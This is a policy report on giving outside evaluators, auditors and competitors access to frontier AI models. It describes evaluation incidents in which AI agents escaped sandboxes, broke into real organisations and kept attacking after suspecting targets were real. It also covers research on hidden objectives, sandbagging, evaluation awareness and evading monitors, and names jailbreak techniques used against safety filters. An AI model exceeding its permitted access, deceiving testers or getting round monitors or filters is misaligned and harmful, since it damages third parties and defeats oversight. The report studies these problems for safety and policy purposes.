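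AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and it was resuming most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In August AISI had also said it wanted METR to carry out an independent review, but METR does not appear to have published one by early December. The two analyses published on 23 October were by AISI's own researchers and by Anthropic, and both organisations had reputations at stake.

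### Irregular's test environment

Irregular, an Israeli company, builds simulated networks that AI developers use to measure their models' hacking skills. After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar behaviour. It found three incidents, across six runs, involving Irregular's environment. In each, Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but the model did have access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

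In the most serious incident, Irregular had invented a company for the models to attack, and its name happened to match a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation.

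The models reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real. The research model stopped. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it was probably attacking a real system, but continued the attack. Mythos 5 considered early on that its target might be real, then wrongly concluded that everything was simulated. Anthropic finds it encouraging that the newest model behaved best, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish a pattern.

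The first incident happened in April, but Anthropic did not find it until 23 or 24 July. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had also broken into a real site whose name matched a fictional target. Meta disclosed a related incident too. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) attributes all three companies' cases to a misconfigured environment that left models connected to the internet.

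ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* confirms that Irregular operated the environments behind all three disclosures. A mistake by one supplier affected the tests of three large companies. No theft was involved, but this is a variant of the worry that an evaluator serving several developers concentrates risk.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why the problem was hard to catch. The company had checked the fictional name, but the real domain was obscure. Incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security software was little help because the logs of a hacking test are full of intended attacks. Irregular also typically has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have longer access before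 release so that they can test more thoroughly, and this might also make the tests safer.

Anthropic shares the blame with Irregular, because it wrote the instructions and ran its models without the usual misuse filters. It acknowledges that both companies could have checked for internet connections beforehand and reviewed the logs more closely. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, when it found the first suspicious transcripts. Irregular has disabled the scenario with the clashing name, expanded its manual checks of what models do and promised a paper on good practice.

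OpenAI responded to the incidents at AISI and Irregular by promising to review how it works with outside testers. The review would cover how OpenAI and the testers agree on the scope of a test, who approves internet access or weaker safeguards, and how they isolate the model and handle credentials. It would also set conditions for stopping a test and reporting an incident.

### The failure inside OpenAI

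The July incident at OpenAI began in a test environment the company had designed to be sealed. Agents had no direct internet access, but they could download approved software through an internal service. They found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to reach the internet. They also used it to leave messages for one another. Many of the agents were stuck on a very difficult hacking test and began looking for the answers on other companies' systems.

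Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, one team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call traced it to the evaluation and advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signals that the company missed or did not act on. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed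 suspicious activity three days later.

OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. The monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company now requires such monitoring in tests of its most capable models. In the most severe cases, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report.

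### Whether outsiders are less safe

| Incident | Where it happened | Cause | First detection | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March | Evaluator | Stolen API key | METR, after about three weeks | About $600,000 of credits |
| Mythos Preview, April | Contractor | Unauthorised users | Possibly the press | Use of a restricted model |
| METR, May | Evaluator | Attempted break-in | Tip-off | None |
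| Irregular, from April | Evaluator's environment, developers' models | Model behaviour | Anthropic, after about three months | Break-ins at several organisations |
| AISI, July | Government evaluator | Model behaviour | AISI, within three days | Limited effects, no lasting harm |
| Hugging Face, July | Developer | Model behaviour | Hugging Face | Stolen credentials and private code |

All three attempts to steal access involved outsiders, which is some evidence for developers' argument that evaluators and contractors give attackers extra ways in. Nobody obtained a copy of a model in any of these cases. The losses were small compared with a theft of weights, partly because METR's stolen key gave access only to public models.

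The incidents that models caused give little reason to think developers are safer than outside evaluators. OpenAI's incident was the most damaging and took nearly eight weeks to contain after the first signs, while AISI's took about three days. METR's initial scan of its own evaluations found no agents attacking third parties. But there are too few incidents to rank the organisations, and developers probably run far more tests than outsiders do.

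Comparing AISI's and Anthropic's rates directly would also be misleading. Agents acted outside the rules in 8% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. AISI's figure includes failed attempts and comes from one hard test with open internet access, whereas most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations are not meant to be connected to the internet.

The hazard seems to come mainly from the tests. At AISI, Irregular and OpenAI, testers had switched off misuse filters to see what the models could do. The models could reach the internet by a route the testers had provided, left open by mistake or failed to foresee. Nobody was monitoring the models closely enough to stop them immediately.

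Many of the tasks were also impossible, or seemed to be. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Some of AISI's agents had misleading instructions, and some of Anthropic's could not reach their simulated targets. An agent that keeps trying a task it cannot finish properly has more reason to look for other ways to finish it.

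OpenAI later found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Testers can't always use these, because some tests need to show what a thief could do with a copy of the model, and a thief would not use them. But the result suggests that clear limits can make a test much safer, and an evaluator could add them without restoring the filters it needs to switch off.

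Moving every test onto the developer's premises would not remove the hazard and could put more valuable systems at risk. OpenAI's agents reached its research infrastructure, while AISI's agents never left the machines that separated them from the institute's other systems. Anthropic runs its cyber evaluations on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. This seems better than using either a developer's main network or an evaluator's hastily built one.

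Hurel and colleagues drew up the RUSI taskforce's seven categories of risk before these incidents. The categories cover thieves, careless staff and abandoned accounts, but not a model that attacks third parties during a test without being told to. Vetting an evaluator's employees would not prevent such an attack, so the developer or the evaluator has to contain the model.

No law required the access in any of these cases. Anthropic chose its contractor and its early customers, and the developers hired Irregular. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on companies' goodwill. Developers were therefore free to set security conditions in all these cases, but the failures still happened.

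A mandate could worsen security by having more organisations run dangerous tests, especially if each built its own environment. But it could also require isolation, live monitoring and quick reporting from everyone who runs these tests. Developers would need to follow the same rules, because they run the tests whether or not outsiders have access.

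## What outsiders find with shallow and deep access

Letting outsiders examine a model is worth the security risk only if they find problems that the developer missed or would not have fixed. In most experiments that compared levels of access, auditors with deeper access found more, especially when the model was hiding an ability. In others, auditors who could only send prompts did as well or better. Government testers have also found serious flaws in commercial products without examining the models' internals, though developers gave them a lot of other help.

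### The argument for white-box audits

Casper and colleagues reviewed research on testing methods and concluded that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They point out that no sample of prompts can prove a model safe, and they also make several more specific arguments.

With black-box access, an auditor looking for a prompt that makes a model misbehave has to change the wording, check whether the reply gets worse and try again. With access to gradients, the auditor can see which changes are likely to work and so needs fewer attempts. An auditor who can alter activations may not need to find the prompt at all. For example, an auditor is unlikely to guess the one rare phrase that triggers a backdoor, but altering the model's activations in different ways may trigger the same behaviour.

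Black-box auditors also can't study the parts of a system separately. When a request for help with a weapon fails, they may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its reply. This matters because a stolen copy of the model would run without the filter. A developer that knows an auditor's questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers helps little, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached an answer.

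Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks are competitive with white-box ones, particularly against language models, and that people write some of the most effective prompts by hand. White-box searches tend to produce strings of gibberish, while black-box searches produce ordinary sentences, so each finds failures that the other would miss. Casper and colleagues reviewed existing research and did not compare auditors who had different levels of access to the same model.

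### A search for a hidden objective

Anthropic ran such a comparison in 2025 as an auditing game, in which one group of researchers trained a model with a known flaw and other groups tried to find it (Marks, Treutlein et al., *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, even by exploiting their errors. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. Anthropic also trained the model not to reveal its objective.

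Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with a model. The three teams that had its weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model through an API, failed.

Only one team worked with shallow access, and a more skilled or luckier team might have done better. The successful teams examined the model's activations with sparse autoencoders, which break them down into features people can often interpret, but they could also search the training data. That data included documents about the reward models' errors, so a well-chosen search term could turn up a strong clue without any white-box work. A regulator might therefore get much of the same benefit by requiring access to training data, which would carry a different security risk from access to weights.

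A black-box method also exposed the objective. When the model wrote the user's side of a conversation instead of its own, it revealed the objective more readily. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow this, but a developer could easily add it to an audit interface.

Auditing games are hard to repeat with human auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that an auditor who has learned the answer can't play the same game again, and that auditors vary in skill. Later experiments have mostly tested methods on many models or used AI agents as auditors.

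### Recovering suppressed abilities

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared prompt attacks with tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or activations. They started with Llama 3, an openly available Meta model with eight billion weights, and applied eight methods meant to remove biology knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They saved versions from different points in training, which gave them 65 models. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks.

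The table shows scores on a multiple-choice test of the hazardous knowledge, for the original model and for four of the eight methods.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

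Someone who tested the second model only with prompts would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone, but tampering brought all of it back. The last method resisted tampering much better, but it damaged the model so badly that the model had trouble writing fluently.

Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat AISI's own prompt attack, which most of the researchers had not seen, on 60. The fine-tuning needed at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

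These results apply most directly to a model whose weights have leaked or whose customers can fine-tune it. For a closed model, fine-tuning may overstate the danger, because it can reveal capabilities that customers couldn't draw out themselves. Che and colleagues regard this as useful caution, since auditors can't test prompt attacks that haven't been invented yet. However, all their models were derived from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common toolkit for running fine-tuning attacks on other models and checking whether they remain useful afterwards.

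A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. For AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, one team trained five models. Some performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and others were decoys that did not sandbag. A second team tried ten ways to tell them apart.

Reading transcripts and urging the models to confess had very little success, because the first team could train a strong model to imitate a weak one closely. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, worked somewhat better until the first team gave the models odd habits, such as switching languages, that set off false alarms. Fine-tuning on a single correct example from the test restored full performance in every case, but it also improved the honest models, so it couldn't reliably identify the ones that were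 hiding their ability.

Fine-tuning would be very useful to an auditor testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but it would still leave the auditor unsure whether the model is deceiving its testers. AISI notes that its promising methods need deeper access than external evaluators often get. It also warns that a password is a crude stand-in for real sandbagging, since a model that chose when to underperform would probably have to reason about it, and that reasoning might reveal the sandbagging.

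### Where black-box methods did as well

The best evidence against Casper and colleagues' position is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in March. The researchers gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained it to deny the behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each model with 13 sets of tools. In each run, the agent could make up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

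With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The two best tools, both black-box, raised this above 50%. They used a second AI model to write many varied openings, then had the target continue a piece of text or write a user's message. One target gave glowing feedback only to people who worked at Anthropic. When asked to write users' messages, it wrote some as if from Anthropic researchers. The agent sent these back, saw the change in tone and worked out the rule.

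White-box tools had mixed results and helped mainly with easier targets, but they sometimes worked far better than conversation. In one group of models that quietly argued against regulating AI, the agent never found the behaviour through conversation but found it 88% of the time with a tool that describes activations in words.

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent then failed to use. The agent sometimes called a tool only five or ten times before returning to conversation, followed a false lead, or saw the hidden behaviour and dismissed it as a quirk. The experiment compares today's agents using today's tools. A better auditor might have got more from the white-box tools, so the results don't set a limit on what deep access can reveal.

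Black-box methods also did well in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor, and mixed them with two harmless models. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model. A human researcher then read the reports and the most suspicious transcripts, and correctly identified all five models within two hours.

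The AI auditor's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, although its thousands of transcripts included clear sabotage by the other two. Cheap automated testing would therefore have missed most of the problem unless someone had time to read the transcripts.

The saboteurs were not trying to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The human auditor also did the same job in Anthropic's real audits and knew what the company's internal work looked like. An outsider using the public API would not have seen the raw reasoning or had that experience.

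The experiments' results conflict less than they first appear to. The sandbagging models' transcripts contained almost no sign of sandbagging, so reading more of them didn't help. The AuditBench models misbehaved under certain conditions, so sending more varied prompts was a good way to catch them. A law that requires only black-box access would probably let auditors find many kinds of misbehavior, but they would have difficulty finding an ability that a model was concealing.

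### Flaws that government testers found

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI. CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a web browser on the customer's behalf. An attacker who combined these flaws with text that hijacked the agent could have taken control of the computer it was using for that session and impersonated the customer on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

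AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing its software, its policies and the training of its filters.

The two institutes also attacked the filters Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests to Claude. They got past the filters by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the request, by hiding harmful exchanges in ciphers, and by breaking requests into harmless-looking pieces. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), one universal jailbreak, a method that worked for many kinds of harmful request, led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching them.

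Both companies said which access had helped. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models that refused fewer requests, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so testers could examine others separately. Anthropic credited early versions of its safeguards, models with different levels of protection, the filters' scores for each request, and documents that included weaknesses it already knew about. Anthropic also found that daily contact and repeated testing over months uncovered more than a single evaluation would have.

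Neither company described giving the institutes weights, activations or gradients. They credited mostly black-box access to several versions of a model, plus information about its safeguards. Much of this falls within the lowest access level that Charnock and colleagues propose, although the filters' scores and the documentation belong to higher levels.

The companies wrote these accounts themselves and had an interest in looking cooperative, but they had little reason to invent flaws in their own products. Some evidence also suggests that safeguards improved. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. AISI could still bypass every system it tested. The UK government's *AI Security Institute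 Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes companies using AISI's findings to strengthen safeguards, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from outside testing and how much from the companies' own work.

Companies appear to act on many findings only privately or not at all. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper et al., November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports from governments, academics and other evaluators. It identified 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response that it attributed to the finding.

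That test is strict, because a company that quietly fixed a flaw would fail it, but outsiders can't tell a quiet fix from no fix. If companies ignore many of the findings they already receive, deeper access will produce more findings without necessarily making models safer. Governments did little to make companies act. Policymakers took up 40 of 211 findings that the researchers could track, and only one case involved binding action.

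### Models that suspect a test

All of this testing becomes less reliable if a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested. Suppose an auditor initially thinks a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and that a safe model always passes the audit. If an unsafe model would fail 80% of the time, a pass lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 17%. If the unsafe model instead recognises nine audits out of ten and behaves well in all of those, it fails only 8% of the time, and a pass lowers the probability only to 48%.

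Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't mean the model acted on that possibility, but an auditor who sees only a polite reply can't tell whether the model would have been as polite to a customer.

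Reading a model's chain of thought has been the simplest remedy, because models often write down their suspicions and plans. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems. A model that can do this much unwritten thinking can also plan more without leaving a record.

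AISI also told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what software can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The test measures how well models can evade a monitor when told to escape, not how often they would choose to.

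White-box tools can detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested, even when the model never puts it into words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic had an AI investigator examine Mythos 5.2's internal states during its audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model linked an internal awareness of being tested to a choice Mythos 5.2 made. For three earlier Claude models, the figures were between 32% and 36%.

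But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Knowing that suspicion influenced a decision doesn't tell an auditor what the model would have done otherwise. An auditor with white-box access could try to find out by suppressing the internal signs of suspicion and running the test again, which a black-box auditor can't do. AISI doesn't think other methods can yet fully replace readable reasoning, so an auditor would want both readable reasoning and white-box access.

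Bad behaviour is informative even when a model suspects it is being tested. After AISI's agents attacked real people during a test in July, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to still treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better in reconstructions of the incident, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or test awareness.

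Apollo Research (2026) calls for external evaluators to have white-box access, citing models' awareness of being tested. Apollo would benefit commercially from such a rule, but the experiments on hidden abilities support its reasoning.

### Access and assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge one system. At the higher levels, they verify more themselves and examine the whole organisation, including models that only employees use. At the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

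Brundage and colleagues place the best current audits at level 1 and recommend that level as the minimum for frontier developers. They say the most advanced companies should soon reach level 2, which involves more access to confidential information and less reliance on the companies' own statements. They don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

The proposal assumes that confidence should rise with access. That assumption is most convincing for questions about the company. Testing OpenAI's finished models would not have revealed that staff had let an evaluation continue after an alert in June, but logs and interviews might have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened long before a final version of the model would have reached outside testers. Apollo wants evaluators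 to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

The evidence is less clear for questions about the model. AuditBench's agent did better with good black-box tools than with most white-box ones. Nobody has audited the same company at several assurance levels to see whether the results differ. The levels are a reasonable guide to what an auditor could check, but they don't measure what an auditor will find.

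Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* discusses how to make results useful now that leading companies have promised to give evaluators access. An auditor who had complete access for a month and found nothing may have used poor methods, looked in the wrong place or overlooked something in the logs. If the report says only that the auditor had full access, the public can't tell whether the model is safe or the audit missed a problem.

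Before examining a new model, an auditor could play an auditing game, using the same methods to look for flaws planted in other models and publishing how many it found. A clean result is much stronger evidence from an auditor who finds nine in ten planted flaws than from one who finds three in ten, though only for flaws that resemble the planted ones. Casper and colleagues also want every audit to state what access and methods the auditor used, which would stop a developer from presenting a week of black-box testing as a thorough inspection. Because companies keep changing their models, Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

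### Independence, time and freedom to publish

An auditor can have enough access and good methods and still produce a misleading report if the developer controls the terms. Brundage and colleagues found that companies usually grant access through individual contracts that the public can't see, and that companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. An auditor that publishes a damaging report may worry about being denied access to the next model.

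Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that people question evaluators' independence and the state of their science, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with them. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. CDT warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

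In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less access than employees have. Because the scheme is voluntary, the assessors have no right to more.

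Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait a set period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Waiting periods would also help with security by making it harder for an auditor to take one developer's methods straight to another. But they might discourage the few people with the skills to do this work.

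The time an auditor needs depends on the question. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor needed two hours, but the AI auditor had already produced the transcripts and the developer's own systems were ready to use. An outsider who has to build tests for an unfamiliar model could spend most of a week getting them to run. Access to the developer's code and documentation would shorten that work, which is one reason Casper and colleagues want auditors to have it. An auditor with deep access for a few days may therefore learn less than one with shallower access for several months.

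Control over publication is harder to settle, because some findings, such as a working jailbreak, are dangerous to publish. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. They also want companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Redaction would protect most sensitive details, but a developer that controlled it could remove an embarrassing finding along with a dangerous one. A regulator that received both versions could compare them.

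## Access for competitors

A competitor can use what it learns about a rival's model in its own products, whereas an auditor is supposed to keep that knowledge secret. Screening for conflicts of interest, as one would with an auditor, is little use here because the competitor's conflict is obvious. Even so, competition law sometimes forces a powerful company to serve its rivals, as it did with British banks. No authority appears to have ordered a developer to open a frontier model to a competitor, but authorities have ordered Apple and Google to share other valuable assets, and both companies have objected on security grounds.

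### What a rival could receive

A rival might want to use a model on the same terms as other customers. It might want to connect its own assistant to a phone or operating system, so that it can do whatever the built-in one does. It might also want data that the dominant company has collected, or the model's weights.

| What the rival gets | Nearest order | What the order covers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on fair terms | EU order to Google, 2026 | Small models already installed on Android phones |
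| Connection to a device or operating system | EU orders to Apple (2025) and Google (2026) | Accessories and AI assistants |
| Underlying data | US court remedy (2025) and EU order (2026), both against Google | Search data |
| Weights | None | – |

The order on using a model covers only models far less capable than frontier models. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, rival AI services must be able to use the models that come with Android, including Gemini Nano, and get the same performance as Google's own services. Other apps could already use these models, so the order mainly guarantees equal treatment. The models are small enough to run on a phone, and their weights are already on the device.

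The US government has instead restricted access to frontier models. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, its June ban on foreign nationals using Fable 5 led Anthropic to suspend the model for every customer, because blocking only foreign nationals was too difficult.

### Phones and AI assistants

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires "gatekeepers", the largest digital platforms, to give other companies' products free access to the operating system and hardware features that the gatekeepers' own products use. Bruegel (2026), an economics think tank, supports applying this requirement to AI services because ordinary antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy.

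In March 2025 the Commission specified how Apple must open iPhone features such as Wi-Fi, audio switching and device pairing. Apple objected that other companies would get unencrypted notifications and details of users' Wi-Fi networks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says New EU Interoperability Rules 'Bad for Our Products'* (2025). This concern is reasonable because notifications often show private messages and a list of networks can reveal where someone has been. Apple's complaint that it would have to give new features away for free is purely commercial.

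Apple challenged both of the Commission's decisions in court, according to MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025). In July 2026 the EU's General Court dismissed a separate case in which Apple disputed its status as a gatekeeper. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, Apple could not use that case to challenge the duty to open its features. FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026), from a group that campaigns for free software, reports that the judges did not rule on the substance of the duty. Apple's security arguments therefore remained untested.

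The order to Google, also from July 2026, lets rival AI assistants act on a phone as well as read from it. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that books a taxi. If the user agreed, assistants could also watch the screen, listen through the microphone or operate apps in the background. Google currently reserves many of these features for its own assistant, Gemini, but has to open most of them to rivals by 1 August 2027.

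Two Google security executives argue against the order in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026). They warn of prompt injection, in which an assistant follows instructions that someone has hidden in a web page or message. A hijacked assistant that can operate other apps could do far more damage than a hijacked chatbot. Twelve outside specialists signed the post, several of them from companies that test or certify products. Apple (2026) also objected to the draft order, though it is bound by the same duty and would benefit from a weaker reading of it.

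Prompt injection is a real danger for Gemini as well as its competitors, so it is a better argument for testing every assistant than for reserving the features for Google's. The order already lets Google require assistants to meet security standards for five of the 11 features, including screen automation, and independent bodies will help certify the assistants. Kleidermacher and Liderman consider this inadequate because the scheme doesn't cover live microphone, camera and screen data. They also object that users must be allowed to bypass the vetting, which a scammer could talk them into doing.

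They further claim that outside certifiers could approve an assistant without any oversight by Google. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, instead reads the order as letting Google approve the certifiers, revoke a certificate and suspend an assistant that threatens serious harm. It raises the concern that Google will use these powers to delay rivals. The criteria include being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which would be hard for a regulator to check.

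The Commission had been much stricter with Apple. It said that a gatekeeper could not exclude other companies simply because it did not trust them, and that lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity as a general excuse. The analysis suggests that the Commission now sees AI assistants as riskier than the accessories in Apple's case. If so, the Commission at first refused to let a gatekeeper vet its rivals but changed its position once the access became deep enough.

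### Search data

Google learns from what people do after a search. If many people leave one page after a second and stay on another for a minute, the second page should probably rank higher. Rivals have far less of this data, especially for unusual searches. The DMA therefore requires Google to share it in anonymised form.

Almost no one accepted Google's first offer to share search data. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* on search data report that the offer excluded AI chatbots and left out between 90% and 100% of unique queries. The July 2026 order lets chatbots with a search function receive the data, so OpenAI could qualify. Recipients may use the data to improve search but not to train general-purpose AI models, and Google does not have to share its algorithms.

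The Commission paid Ted, a privacy consultant, to help design the anonymisation, which Ted explains in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*. Google first removes user identifiers and exact times and breaks search histories into separate queries, with a narrow exception for short runs of refined searches. It then deletes any query containing a word or name that fewer than 50 people searched for in the past year, along with the longest 5% of queries in each language. Finally, it makes locations vague enough that at least 1,000 users share each combination of place, device type and language.

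A recipient must keep the data in a separate computing environment, delete it after 13 months and never try to identify anyone. An independent auditor checks these arrangements before the data arrives and every year afterwards. Google can reject companies under EU sanctions or controlled by a foreign state that poses a serious security risk.

Google said its testers had identified users in less than two hours, which The Next Web's *Google’s top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU* found technically plausible. The independent researcher Lukasz Olejnik called the plan "one of the biggest risks in Europe this year", according to TechRadar. Both were criticising the draft. Ted replies that Google looked for the worst cases, ignored the restrictions on recipients and mostly did not check whether its identifications were correct. Google's objection served its own interests, but its tests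 also exposed weaknesses, which the Commission fixed by removing advertisements from the data, using larger regions and raising the minimum group size.

*Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google executive Nick Fox warning that queries could be hacked once they left Google's data centres. The order cannot remove that risk, because each rival will hold its own copy of the data, but the anonymisation limits what a thief could learn from a stolen copy.

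Google appealed against both July orders on 29 September. It also asked the court to suspend them, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Sharing is due to start in January 2027, so there is no record of leaks or misuse to examine yet.

An American court ordered something similar in September 2025, after finding that Google had illegally maintained a search monopoly. Judge Amit Mehta required Google to give "qualified competitors" some of the data behind its search index and some data on how people use its results. A qualified competitor must meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete in search. Google had argued that the government's broader request would let rivals reverse-engineer its search engine, and Mehta narrowed the request partly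 to prevent copying. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to pause the data sharing.

The American and European orders both specify who may receive Google's search data, for what purpose and with what security. An order on AI models could set the same conditions. But model weights are the product itself, whereas search data only helps a rival build its own search engine.

### Windows and the CrowdStrike outage

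On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The update made CrowdStrike's software look for a 21st value in a list of 20. The software ran partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error could crash the whole computer.

A Microsoft spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company could not wall off Windows the way Apple does with its operating system, because of a 2009 commitment to the European Commission. Microsoft had promised to give other security companies the same access to Windows that its own security products had. If that commitment kept CrowdStrike's software in the kernel, a competition remedy contributed to a disaster.

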